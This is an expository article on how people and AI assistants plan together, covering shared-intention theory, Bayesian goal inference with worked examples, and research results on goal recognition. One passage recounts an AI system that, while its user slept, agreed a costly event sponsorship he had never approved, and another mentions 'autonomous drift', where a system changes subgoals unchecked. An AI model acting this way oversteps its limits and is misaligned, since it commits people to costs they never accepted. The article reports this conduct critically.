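# Joint planning between people and AI systems: inferring intentions, aligning values and coordinating many agents

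## What planning together involves

In joint planning, two or more partners decide together how to reach a goal, divide the steps between them and revise the plan as they go. People do this when they cook a meal, paint a house or write a grant application together. Around 1990, philosophers began to give exact accounts of joint planning to explain what turns several individual acts into one joint act, and computer scientists did so to build programs that could work in teams. AI systems now search, write, send messages and make bookings over many steps, and a person who starts by giving such a system an order often ends up making a plan with it. Here, an assistant means an AI system that plans and acts with a person. Their joint plan assigns steps to both, and both commit to carrying it out.

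Suppose a person and an assistant are planning a one-day workshop for forty people. They need a date, a venue, lunch and invitations. Two venues are available. One is a cheap community hall on the edge of the city, a long bus ride from the station. The other is a meeting room beside the station that has a lift but costs several times as much. The person has asked for "somewhere good". The assistant does not know whether low cost or easy access matters more to her, and she may not have thought about it yet.

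### Orders, errands and joint plans

If the person tells the assistant to book the community hall for 14 May, she has already done the planning. The assistant only has to make the booking, so its ignorance about cost and access does no harm. If she tells it to sort out a venue and let her know when it is done, she has delegated the choice. The assistant then commits her to a contract based on its guess about what matters to her, and she learns of the guess when the invoice comes. In a joint plan, they keep the choice open while they share what they know. The assistant presents both venues and points out that the hall would need a hired coach. The person remembers that two of the guests use wheelchairs. That changes the budget, which changes the lunch. Each partner's next step depends on what the other has just found out.

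An incident from early 2026 shows why the difference matters. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a study of who should be liable when AI systems cause harm, retells a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI system to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it contacted people connected with the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

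Yao distinguishes pure tool use, collaborative planning and "autonomous drift", in which the system changes its own subgoals without checking with anyone. Yao classes the Davos case as collaborative planning in which the person decides what to do and the system decides how. That classification is generous, because nobody asked Heyneman about the sponsorship before agreeing to it, so he never committed to that step. In the stricter sense of a joint plan, this was a delegated task that went wrong. Yao comes close to saying this when proposing a test for such cases, which is whether the payment was part of a shared plan about means or a route that the system chose and never presented to him.

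The roles can be reversed. In *Mata v. Avianca*, which Yao also discusses, lawyers filed a brief citing judicial opinions that ChatGPT had made up. The system supplied the content and the people acted on it. Although the lawyers could have looked the cases up, this was not joint planning, because they contributed no judgement of their own to the step that mattered.

### Goals, intentions, values and rewards

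A goal is the outcome that a plan should bring about, such as having forty people in a suitable room, with lunch, on the day. An intention is what a person means to do or have done, and how. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) distinguishes desires, which describe states that someone may prefer, from intentions, which are commitments to a course of action and keep behaviour steady by limiting what is still up for discussion.

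The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. His *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022) uses the example of a plan to visit his sister in Boston next month. The plan gives him a problem to solve (he needs a ticket), rules out some options (a ticket to Paris), and leaves other matters open, such as how to get from the airport to her house. He can trust himself to settle those later, when he will know more, and settling them now would often be silly. Plans are normally partial in this way. To be rational, the planner should fill the gaps in time, keep the plan consistent with his other plans, and not reopen it without new information.

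*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) adds that people need not intend the side effects they expect. The person who picks the community hall expects some guests to arrive late but does not intend it. So her acceptance of a plan gives an assistant poor evidence that she wanted everything that came with it. Her words can be ambiguous too. Li, Zhu and Narechania (2026), in *Alignment-Process-Outcome*, distinguish explicit intents from implicit ones, the unspoken preferences and tacit knowledge that continue to shape a partner's judgement. In their example, someone says "I'm okay with that", which may mean support or reluctant compliance.

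Values are what a person cares about beyond the task at hand and would endorse on reflection. The workshop's host may believe that no colleague should miss an event because they can't climb the stairs, even if she didn't think of this while comparing prices. Researchers who separate intent alignment (the assistant does what the person means) from value alignment (it serves what she cares about) rely on this difference between intentions and values.

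Researchers usually model this kind of planning as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states *s* (here, what the partners have booked, who has replied and how much money is left) and a set of actions *a*. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. A reward function R(s, a) scores how good it is to take that action in that state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, and solving the MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total of discounted reward, E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)].

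An assistant rarely knows the whole state. The partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, covers that case. It adds observations *o* and a function O(o | s′, a) that gives the probability of each observation. The assistant now acts on a belief *b*, a probability for every state that might be the true one, and after each action and observation it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

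In the workshop example, the hidden part of the state is what the person cares about. The community hall earns a high reward if cost matters more to them than access, and a low reward if access matters more. The assistant might start by giving each possibility a probability of one half. If the person then asks about ramps, that observation shifts the assistant's belief towards access. Inverse planning estimates how likely such a question is under each goal, and infers the person's goal by finding the one that would make their behaviour sensible. Assistance games also start from this structure, with the person and assistant sharing one reward that only the person knows.

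However, the formalism does not represent intention separately. A policy maps situations to actions, and its definition does not distinguish a course of action already decided on from one that is merely attractive at the moment. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines intention for systems modelled as MDPs, building on earlier work that compared such systems with ones designed around beliefs, desires and intentions. A separate definition is needed because reward alone does not commit a system to a plan, and a partner can rely on a plan mainly because of that commitment.

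### A partner in thought

Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, ask what it would take for an AI system to be a partner in thought, rather than a tool for thought like earlier software. Planning is one of several kinds of shared thinking they consider, and they describe three forms of it. Partners may make a joint decision, as when the person and the assistant choose the venue together. They may cooperate in a decentralised way, each doing their own part with nobody directing the whole. For example, the person rings the speakers while the assistant collects quotes for lunch. Or one may help with the other's goal or task, as when the assistant sees the person comparing train times and offers to draft directions for the guests.

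A joint decision leaves time for talk, so a wrong idea of the person's priorities can come out before it causes problems. Decentralised cooperation leaves less time, so the person and the assistant can each do their work well but follow incompatible plans. For example, the assistant might order a sit-down lunch while the person is telling the speakers that there will be a buffet.

Collins and colleagues identify three difficulties: inferring goals reliably, aligning values and intentions, and scaling up to many agents. An agent is any AI program that takes actions of its own. Solving one of these problems does not solve the others. An assistant might correctly infer that the person wants the cheapest venue and still serve her badly, because she would have changed her mind if anyone had mentioned the staircase. And a method that works for one person with two possible priorities may fail once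 a caterer's booking agent and a travel agent join in, each seeing only part of what the others are doing.

They also ask three things of a good partner, put here from the person's side: it understands me, I understand it, and we both understand the world. Designers of assistants have an obvious reason to work on the first, but the second is easier to neglect. If the person cannot tell whether the assistant has booked a room or only asked for a quote, she will either book it again or wrongly leave it unbooked, even if the assistant understood what she wanted. The third is just as necessary, since two partners who understand each other perfectly can still send forty people to a hall that holds thirty.

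### What makes a plan shared

Two strangers on a crowded pavement adjust to each other's steps to avoid a collision, sometimes with great skill, but they are not taking a walk together. Bratman borrows this example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert to show that coordination is not enough for acting together, and then tries to identify conditions that would be enough.

Bratman's answer, for two people who intend to travel to Boston together, has five parts. Each intends that they both make the trip. Each intends that it come about partly through the other's intention, which rules out one throwing the other into the boot of a car. Each intends that their subplans mesh, meaning that both can be carried out together, and that each will respond to what the other does. Each one's intention will last, other things being equal, if and only if the other's does. Finally, all of this is largely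 out in the open, so each can find out what the other intends. Bratman argues that when these intentions work as intentions normally do, the rest follows. For example, if I intend that we both get there and I know that you cannot manage your luggage, ordinary means-end reasoning gives me a reason to help you carry it.

Two features of Bratman's account are relevant to AI assistants. Partners can plan a trip together for different reasons, so joint planning does not require them to share all their underlying concerns. It also does not require them to have obligations to each other. Bratman imagines a string quartet whose members have all been reading Ayn Rand and insist that they have no such obligations, but who can still play together. He thinks moral obligations are common in shared activity but separable from its basic structure.

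Two agents can share an intention, and know that they share it, and still fail to carry it out together. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) illustrates this with a convoy of two cars, in which both drivers intend that A will lead until B knows his way home. If A makes an unexpected turn, B may conclude that A is lost and has given up, and make other plans. Or if B pulls over with engine trouble, A may assume that B now recognises the road, and drive on. The plan can fail in these ways even though neither driver has behaved badly, because each could have privately dropped the goal and the other has to guess whether he did.

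Their repair is a definition. A single party has a persistent goal *p* if it believes that *p* does not yet hold, wants *p* to hold at some point, and goes on wanting it until it believes that *p* has come about or never can. Two parties have a *joint* persistent goal if they mutually believe that *p* does not yet hold and that both want it, and if, until they mutually believe that *p* is achieved or impossible (or that the reason for wanting it has lapsed), each is in one of these states:

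- it does not believe that *p* holds, and it wants *p* to come about;
- it believes that *p* holds, and it wants this to become mutual belief;
- it believes that *p* can never hold, and it wants this to become mutual belief.

It follows as a theorem that a partner who privately learns that the goal has been met or is impossible stops pursuing it and becomes committed to telling the other. If the station room turns out to be taken, the assistant must tell the person before moving on to something else. Once the caterer has confirmed, it must say so, or the person will ring the caterer again. Cohen and Levesque (1991) explain in *Teamwork* that partners accept this overhead because it lets them share the load in a way that survives certain failures and misunderstandings. The proof rests on convenient assumptions, including that the partners can always reach mutual belief eventually. That assumption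 can easily fail in practice, for example when an assistant's session closes before it has reported.

Mutual belief, or common belief, requires that everyone believe something, that everyone believe that everyone believes it, and so on without end. In *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2023) argue that joint behaviour does not require common belief, although most theorists had for decades thought it did. In their example, General Y, too weak to attack alone, sets traps behind the enemy and leaves a soldier to inform General Z, who will arrive the next day at noon. At 11:30 a false message convinces Y that Z has been captured. Z arrives anyway, learns of the traps and attacks, and the traps stop the enemy's retreat. The two generals defeat the enemy together without ever sharing a common belief about it, because Z does not know before noon that there is an enemy,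 and Y thinks after 11:30 that Z will never come.

They conclude that it is enough for each party to hold the right beliefs about the other when it acts on the plan. They call this action-stamped common belief and prove that it is, in a certain sense, both necessary and sufficient. Partners need full common belief only when they must act simultaneously. This result is encouraging for people and assistants, who often work at different hours. If the assistant sends the invitations at night and the person books the speakers' hotel in the morning, a reliable record of what the assistant did can serve the same purpose as the soldier whom General Y left behind.

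A workshop requires dozens of actions, whereas the convoy requires only one simple one. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, developed the SharedPlans theory for larger undertakings. A group has a collaborative plan when its members mutually believe in a way of doing the task (a "recipe"), when each intends that the group's action be done and that the others succeed in their parts, and when individuals or subgroups have plans for the parts. Any of these may be incomplete, so the theory distinguishes full SharedPlans from partial ones. It describes planning as gradually extending a partial plan and revising it whenever a belief turns out to be wrong.

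The main example is a dinner. Kate makes the appetiser, Dan makes the lasagne, and they make dessert together. Kate need not know how Dan layers his lasagne, but they cannot both use the same pan at the same time, so each has to watch for conflicts and mention them. For the dessert, both must know how they will make it. A person and an assistant can divide the planning of the workshop in the same way. The person need not know how the assistant compares caterers, as long as it keeps within the budget, but they choose the venue together, so both must know how they will do it.

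Grosz and Kraus also allow partners to contract out a step, as Kate and Dan might by hiring someone to redo their floors. A joint plan can therefore include a delegated task, provided that both partners know which task it is and on what terms it was delegated. Heyneman ran into trouble in Davos because no such terms existed for spending money.

Under any of these theories, a shared plan can still be a poor one. Li and colleagues argue that partners who agree on everything may move quickly to a mediocre solution because nobody has a reason to explore alternatives. Their argument is conceptual and has no data behind it, but it is easy to imagine a person and an assistant who both think first of price booking the hall quickly without considering other options.

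### What behaviour can supply

Much of this requires only the right behavior. The assistant can show mutual responsiveness by changing the lunch order when the person moves the date. It can help the subplans mesh by checking each booking against her diary and budget before making it. It can also keep a list of open questions and report every success and dead end. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) describes an early version of such reporting in a system named STEAM, whose programs communicate to reach mutual belief, following rules taken from the theory of the convoy.

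Other conditions are harder to judge from behaviour. Bratman requires each partner's persistence to depend on the other's, so an observer would have to see what the assistant does when the person calls the workshop off, as well as how steadily it works while she remains keen. Openness is only partly observable. A log or a shared document lets the person see the plan, but the assistant has beliefs about her beliefs only if one is willing to credit it with beliefs at all.

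A list of actions cannot settle whether the assistant *intends* that they hold the workshop together, partly through her intention. Yao says that current systems form no such intentions, hold no normative commitments and cannot take part in genuine common knowledge. According to Yao, they create a "functional illusion" of shared activity, which is dangerous in practice because people who mistake it for the real thing delegate more and check less. Schmidt and Loidolt (2023), in *Interacting with Machines*, take a somewhat milder view. They accept a weak partnership when a machine works towards a goal that a human has defined, even if no human has foreseen everything it might do. Strong, social partnership requires partners who are broadly equal as subjects, and they argue that meeting even the strictest criteria of autonomy would not be enough to qualify a machine.

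A good reply to Yao, based on Bratman's own text, is that an assistant may fail the conditions as written and still be a partner. Yao lists them as conditions that "must obtain" for joint action, but Bratman offers them as sufficient and expressly leaves open whether they are necessary. He allows that different psychological mechanisms might serve the same function. He also allows that even in people the complicated contents may be tacit, consisting of dispositions to keep track of one another and to notice when one has let the other down.

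Strasser and Wilby argue in *The AI-Stance* that machines can take part in joint action, and they reject two views that would rule this out. They reject Donald Davidson's view that an intentional action requires a whole coherent web of beliefs, because infants and some animals appear to act jointly without one. They also reject John Searle's view that it requires a biological mind, because living things may be only one way of realising agency. They propose a minimal kind of joint action that requires less of the machine than of the human, and they do not treat the machine as a full moral agent. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) goes further and counts a human and a machine together as a genuine collective agent if their goals align, their functions complement each other and their interaction is stable, without requiring shared consciousness. Similarly, *Characterizing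 AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes AI agency without requiring human-like mental states.

The functional reading seems good enough for organising a workshop. If the system in the Davos case had asked Heyneman about the sponsorship before agreeing to it, nobody would have needed to ask about its intentions. But an intention also covers cases that nobody has discussed, which a record of good conduct does not do by itself. If the hall floods the night before, a colleague who intends the workshop to succeed will look for another room with wheelchair access. The person has to infer whether an assistant would do the same from how it has acted elsewhere, and that inference becomes weaker the less the new case resembles the old ones.

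## Inferring a person's goal from actions and words

An assistant that shares a plan with someone has to work out that person's goal from what they do and say, usually before they have done or said much. People do this constantly. If a colleague walks to the fridge, looks inside and closes it, most observers would guess that he is hungry. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar example to explain theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. Cognitive scientists who work on Bayesian theory of mind model such guesses as inverse planning, which means working back from actions to the goal that would make them sensible.

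In a well-known experiment that Mao and colleagues describe, observers watch from above as a figure crosses a campus to get lunch. Food trucks can park in two opposite corners, and the figure sees only part of the campus at a time. If it walks past the first truck, looks round the corner and then turns back, an observer can infer that it hoped to find a better truck round the corner but didn't. A single path thus gives evidence of both what the figure wants and what it believed when it set out.

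Researchers have also trained neural networks to make such inferences from examples, without building in the assumption that people plan, but this takes much more data. One such network, ToMnet (2018), needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old baby, according to a critic whom Mao and colleagues cite. A baby who learned that way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day.

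### Inverse planning step by step

The assistant starts with a list of possible goals, here easy access and low cost, and gives each a probability of 0.5.

Next it needs a human model, which is a set of assumptions about how people act given their goals. A model in which people always take the best action would be too brittle, because one slip would rule out the true goal for good. Most researchers use the Boltzmann rule instead, which makes people noisily rational:

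P(a | s, g) = exp(−β · Q_g(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(−β · Q_g(s, a′))

Here Q_g(s, a) is the expected total cost of reaching goal *g* if the person takes action *a* in situation *s* and acts sensibly afterwards. Lower-cost actions are more probable, and the rationality parameter β sets how strongly cost affects the choice. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and when β is large the person almost always takes the lowest-cost action.

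Suppose the person opens the listing for the room beside the station. If she wants easy access, starting there leads to a total cost of 4, in some unit of effort. Starting with the community hall would cost 6, because she would read about the bus ride and then have to look again. If she wants low cost, she must compare both prices anyway, so either start costs 5. With β = 1, the rule gives:

P(station | easy access) = e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) = 0.881

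P(station | low cost) = e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁵) = 0.5

The assistant then applies Bayes' rule, b′(g) ∝ P(a | s, g) · b(g). This is the POMDP update with the goal as the hidden part of the state. The goal does not change between steps, so the sum over transitions disappears. Its belief in easy access rises from 0.5 to 0.881 × 0.5 / (0.881 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.638.

The person's words update the belief in the same way. She now asks for "somewhere central". If she would say this with probability 0.6 when she wants easy access and 0.1 when she wants low cost, the probability that she wants easy access rises from 0.638 to 0.638 × 0.6 / (0.638 × 0.6 + 0.362 × 0.1) = 0.914.

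The choice of β affects the inference more than one might expect. The table gives the belief that she wants easy access for three values of β, after she opens one of the two listings and again after she asks for somewhere central.

| β | Opens station listing | Then "somewhere central" | Opens hall listing | Then "somewhere central" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.857 | 0.500 | 0.857 |
| 1 | 0.638 | 0.914 | 0.193 | 0.589 |
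| 3 | 0.666 | 0.923 | 0.005 | 0.029 |

Raising β barely helps when she opens the station listing. Someone looking for a low price would open the same listing half the time, so the assistant's belief that she wants easy access can't exceed two thirds on that evidence. A higher β also makes it harder to recover if she wants easy access but opens the hall listing by mistake. At β = 1, her next sentence corrects most of the error in the assistant's belief. At β = 3, the assistant has already nearly ruled out her real goal, and its belief hardly changes when she says what she wants.

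Multiplying the two likelihoods also assumes that the click and the words are independent once the goal is fixed. If she says "central" only because she just read the word in the listing, the assistant counts one piece of evidence twice.

### Words as part of a joint plan

The numbers 0.6 and 0.1 were made up. A working assistant needs a way to get such numbers for any sentence a person might say. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) present one, called CLIPS, in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*.

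CLIPS models the person as planning for both herself and the assistant. For each possible goal, a search algorithm works out what each of them would have to do. The Boltzmann rule then turns the costs into probabilities for pairs of actions, one hers and one the assistant's, which gives a joint policy π. The model also derives her words from this policy. At each step she may speak. If she does, the model looks some steps ahead in the policy, keeps the salient actions (such as handing over a key or unlocking a door) and picks a few of them at random to form a command. This reflects how people talk about their plans without reciting them in full.

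A language model handles the last step, from command to sentence. Given the command to hand over a blue key and a few worked examples, it supplies the probability that a speaker would phrase it as "Hand me the blue key". The assistant hears only the sentence *u*, so it adds up the probabilities over every command *c* that could have produced it:

P(u | s, π) = Σ_c P(u | c) · P(c | s, π)

In the workshop, the person is more likely to say "Could you ask them about a ramp?" if her plan has the assistant calling venues about access than if her plan is to compare prices.

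The full update combines her words with her action, written aᴴ:

b′(g, π) ∝ b(g, π) · P(u | s, π) · P(aᴴ | s, π)

The assistant's own action is left out of this formula because it carries no information about her goal. The policy π covers both partners, and earlier work on cooperative inference treated both partners' actions as evidence, but this can mislead the assistant. Suppose that it has not yet contacted a caterer. In the joint plan for a workshop with lunch, it would have done so by now. If it counts its own inactivity as evidence, it will conclude that she probably doesn't want lunch and will continue to do nothing, even though the inactivity came from its own uncertainty. An outside observer could reasonably use both partners' actions, but the assistant must treat its own as interventions, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mark with the do-operator that Judea Pearl introduced for reasoning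 about causes.

CLIPS was tested in two simulated settings. In the 30 Doors, Keys & Gems problems, a person in a grid of rooms wants one of four coloured gems, and the assistant can fetch keys or unlock doors. In the 25 VirtualHome problems, the person and the assistant do household tasks such as laying a table. Many of the instructions are ambiguous. In one problem, the person asks for a red key when there are three, and only her route shows which one she needs. In another, she puts three plates on the table and asks for forks and knives without saying how many.

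In Doors, Keys & Gems, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 when it used only the words and 0.31 when it used only the actions. In VirtualHome, the figures were 0.63, 0.37 and 0.25. No method could reach 1, because some problems do not contain enough information to settle the goal. One hundred people recruited online each judged fifteen of the gem problems and gave the true goal an average probability of 0.67. Their average goal judgements correlated at 0.93 with those of CLIPS and at 0.15 with those of the actions-only version. Because its inferences were better, CLIPS also needed fewer steps in the gem problems, where the other methods that produced full plans needed 1.26 to 1.68 times as many.

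The low scores for actions alone may not generalize, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote the problems to vary how much the actions and words reveal, and the person in them was simulated. The results do show that each source can resolve ambiguity in the other, so a booking assistant has good reason to look at the listings a person has opened before interpreting her message.

CLIPS also has to evaluate every goal on its list, and every plan and command that goes with it. This is manageable with four gems, but a workshop with ten yes-or-no requirements (such as a lift, parking and vegan food) has 1,024 possible goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method stops working once the list grows long enough.

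### How well recent models infer goals

A language model that reads everything and names the goal directly would not need the list of plans and commands. This approach worked badly in the 2024 gem problems, though that result is now of historical interest. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images, gave the true goal a probability of 0.29, compared with 0.25 for an even guess among four gems.

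Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, tested newer models on four standard planning domains, including stacking blocks and delivering packages. They gave each model the rules, the starting state, a list of possible goals and between 10 and 100 per cent of the actions in someone's plan, and the model scored every goal. They compared the models with a symbolic program that uses landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a given goal must contain. The program picks the goal with the largest share of its landmarks already observed.

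Gusmão and colleagues counted an answer as accurate if the true goal was among those the model ranked tied for first. A model can score well on this measure by ranking many goals tied for first, so they also reported precision, which divides the credit by the number of goals in the tie.

| Recogniser | Accuracy, 10% of actions | Accuracy, all actions | Precision, 10% of actions | Precision, all actions |
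|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 44.8% | 98.8% | 39.4% | 89.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 96.9% | 27.6% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% | 14.9% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% | 16.4% | 32.1% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 24.5% | 3.0% | 23.9% |

GPT-4o did about as well when it saw a tenth of the plan as when it saw all of it. It seems to have picked goals that looked plausible for the domain and largely ignored the evidence. GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller open model, used the evidence almost as well as the landmark program. Its early lead in accuracy came partly from naming nearly five goals at a time, but with the whole plan visible it was the most precise of all. Many of Qwen's failures were empty or garbled answers.

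These results do not show that GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model when the tests ran, is worse at understanding people than a small open model. The prompt asked for scores first and an explanation afterwards, so that the explanation would not bias the scores. But GPT-OSS produced between 7,000 and 11,000 tokens per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4, so it probably reasoned at length before giving any scores. The prompt also did not mention that actions might be missing from the sequence, and some models mistook the gaps for impossible moves. Gusmão and colleagues leave open whether asking for the reasoning first would help.

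Real people give messier evidence. In *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025) asked 348 participants to wear camera glasses and act out 165 short scripts, such as looking at an empty ingredient box. Models had to infer what the wearer would want from a digital assistant, using the video, an audio transcript, the state of apps such as the calendar, and a history of earlier recordings. With four goals to choose from, the best model was right 84 per cent of the time and humans 93 per cent. When the models had to write the goal themselves, even the larger ones wrote a relevant one only 55 per cent of the time.

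The models in that study, including GPT-4.1, are no longer the strongest, and a language model made up the contents of the apps. The two tasks were also scored differently, so 84 and 55 are not directly comparable. Still, picking a goal from a short list seems to have been much easier for these models than coming up with one, as a real assistant has to do.

### People who plan badly

The Boltzmann rule allows for random slips but not for poor planning, because it treats every action as a noisy choice based on a correct evaluation of long-run consequences. Real people sometimes fail to foresee those consequences, for example when they lock themselves out of their houses.

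Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, modeled people as making three kinds of mistakes. They may briefly confuse their goal with a similar one. They may plan only a few steps ahead and rank their options imperfectly, with a limited search budget drawn at random each time they plan. They may also intend one action and carry out another. An observer using this model infers a person's goal while allowing for all of these mistakes.

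In one test case, a figure wants a red gem behind two locked doors, and each key works only once. The figure uses its key on the first door without collecting the others, and gets stuck. Human observers recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, even though they could see that it would fail. The model with limited planning made the same inference. The Boltzmann model's inference shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the figure could still reach without a key, because in that model nobody would throw away a chance at what they wanted. In another case, someone stacking lettered blocks spells "paer". Human observers inferred "pear", while the Boltzmann model rated words such as "reap" as more likely because they take fewer moves to reach.

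Across all cases, the richer model's inferences correlated with average human judgements at 0.87 for the gems and 0.86 for the blocks. However, models that allowed only for slips did slightly better on simple slips, and the Boltzmann rule worked well in the blocks task when the figure soon corrected its planning mistakes. The samples were small, with 18 and 27 people after exclusions. Participants inferred the goals well but were poor at naming what had gone wrong, identifying slips correctly only 20 per cent of the time.

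Suppose the person planning the workshop pays a deposit on the community hall before she has thought about the two guests in wheelchairs. Under a Boltzmann model with a high β, the deposit is strong evidence that access does not matter to her. If the assistant instead uses a model that assumes limited planning, the deposit may only mean that she had not yet thought about the guest list, so the assistant will still tell her that the hall has stairs.

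### Goals that nobody listed

Alanqary and colleagues assume a fixed list of goals, as CLIPS does. If the true goal is not on the list, the probabilities don't show it, because Bayes' rule still makes them add up to 1. In the worked example, the assistant ended with a belief of 0.914 in easy access. Suppose the person really wanted restaurants nearby, so that the speakers could have dinner together. She would have been about as likely to open the same listing and use the same words as if she had wanted easy access. If the list had included this third goal from the start, with equal priors, the belief in easy access would have reached only 0.477, the same as the belief in restaurants, so the assistant's confidence came largely from the missing goal.

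One remedy is to let a language model propose goals as the evidence comes in. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a robot that helps someone cook. The method, BALI, starts from a vague request such as "I want a sweet, healthy breakfast". After each action by the cook, a language model summarizes what has happened in one sentence, proposes dishes that fit, drops those that no longer do and scores the rest. The robot then searches a few steps ahead for an action that suits the likely dishes, and can ask a question when its uncertainty is high.

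Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated sessions built from 30 recipes that the robot did not know in advance. When BALI could not ask questions, its best guess was right at 57.5 per cent of time steps, and the true dish was among its top three guesses at 98 per cent. That best-guess score was only slightly higher than those of a small language model working alone (56.4 per cent) and GOOD, an earlier method that infers open-ended goals from dialogue (56.7 per cent). Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, also working alone, scored 45.4 per cent. BALI was much better than all three at keeping the right dish among its top guesses and at avoiding useless steps, taking 4.9 per session against 11 to 13 for the others. When it could ask questions, it asked about two per session and its best guess was right 75 to 79 per cent of the time, so most of the gain in naming the dish came from asking.

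These simulated cooks never changed their minds or made mistakes, so the method has not yet been tested on people like those Alanqary and colleagues modelled. There were three trials with a real robot, with volunteers from the same research group, and the robot needed 12 to 14 seconds of computation before each step. BALI also replaces the likelihoods of a proper Bayesian model with scores from a language model, which makes its confidence harder to interpret. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a compromise for CLIPS, in which a language model proposes the hypotheses and the Bayesian calculation still weighs them. This would keep the inference properly Bayesian for the proposed goals, but it would still miss any goal that the language model did not propose.

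### Intentions that change along the way

People also move from one part of a task to the next. The person may finish with the venue and turn to the speakers' hotel, and an assistant that still thinks she is choosing a venue will get in her way. Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference*, track such changes over a known list of subtasks. Their assistant sees where the person is but not which action she chose, so it averages over the actions that could have brought her there:

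p′(j) ∝ p(j) · Σₐ P(s′ | s, a) · P(a | s, j)

Here p(j) is the probability that she is working on subtask *j*. When she finishes a subtask, the assistant simulates what a sensible person would do next and uses the result as its new starting belief.

The human model replaces β with two rationality rates. The first, *q*, applies to single moves: the person makes the best move with probability q + (1 − q)/n, where *n* is the number of available moves, and each of the others with probability (1 − q)/n. Unlike the Boltzmann rule, this makes a disastrous mistake exactly as likely as a harmless one. The second rate, α, applies to the choice of the next subtask. Lin and colleagues then trained a neural network to act on the resulting beliefs, so that the assistant accounts for its uncertainty when planning instead of relying only on its best guess.

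They tested the method with simulated people in a maze with nine subtasks. The assistant earned an average reward of 775.21 when it inferred the person's intention, 776.07 when it was told the intention and 773.42 when it had no information about it. Inference therefore raised the reward by about 0.2 per cent. A simpler assistant that treated its best guess as certain gained more from inference, going from 754.47 to 763.13, but still earned less than the first assistant. It may matter little who does what in the maze, since any subtask the assistant completes is useful. In the workshop example, where two people can book different hotels for the same speaker, a wrong idea of what the other is doing would do more harm. Experiments with real people in tasks of that kind would test the method better.

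### What behaviour cannot settle

All these methods assume something about how a person's goals lead to her actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this relationship cannot be learned from her behaviour alone.

They describe a person by a reward function R, which contains everything she wants, and a planner *p*, which contains all her rationality, irrationality and bias. The planner turns the reward into a policy, p(R) = π. The assistant sees π and wants R. To make its task as easy as possible, they let it know π perfectly, including what she would do in situations that never arise. The trouble is that for any reward whatever there is some planner that yields exactly her behaviour. Several such pairs are very simple:

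- she wants nothing at all, and her planner produces this behaviour regardless of the reward;
- she gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever she in fact does, and her planner takes the largest immediate reward;
- she wants the opposite of what she seems to want, and her planner always picks the worst action for getting it.

In the workshop example, the last pair describes a host who wants to keep wheelchair users out but is so bad at it that she always books the room with the lift. No future booking could refute this description, because it predicts the same bookings as the sensible reading.

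Armstrong and Mindermann show that such theories cannot be dismissed in the usual scientific way, by preferring simpler ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Every candidate pair must reproduce her behaviour, so none can be much simpler than a description of that behaviour, and the degenerate pairs add almost nothing to it. The sensible account adds more because it must separate her wishes from her biases. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few extra symbols, so the malicious host is about as simple to describe as the kind one.

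Guessing wrong matters in practice. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, points out that if two physical theories make identical predictions, an engineer can use either. But an assistant that acts on a person's reward will do opposite things for the kind host and the malicious one. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward that fits the host's behaviour makes the assistant's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

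The result has limits, some of which Armstrong and Mindermann state themselves. It depends on using a "reasonable" programming language to measure simplicity, and nobody has a settled account of what makes a language reasonable. It also leaves room for methods that work well on well-specified problems. These methods need a normative assumption, a claim about the person's reward or planner that observation cannot establish. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must already share many such assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational.

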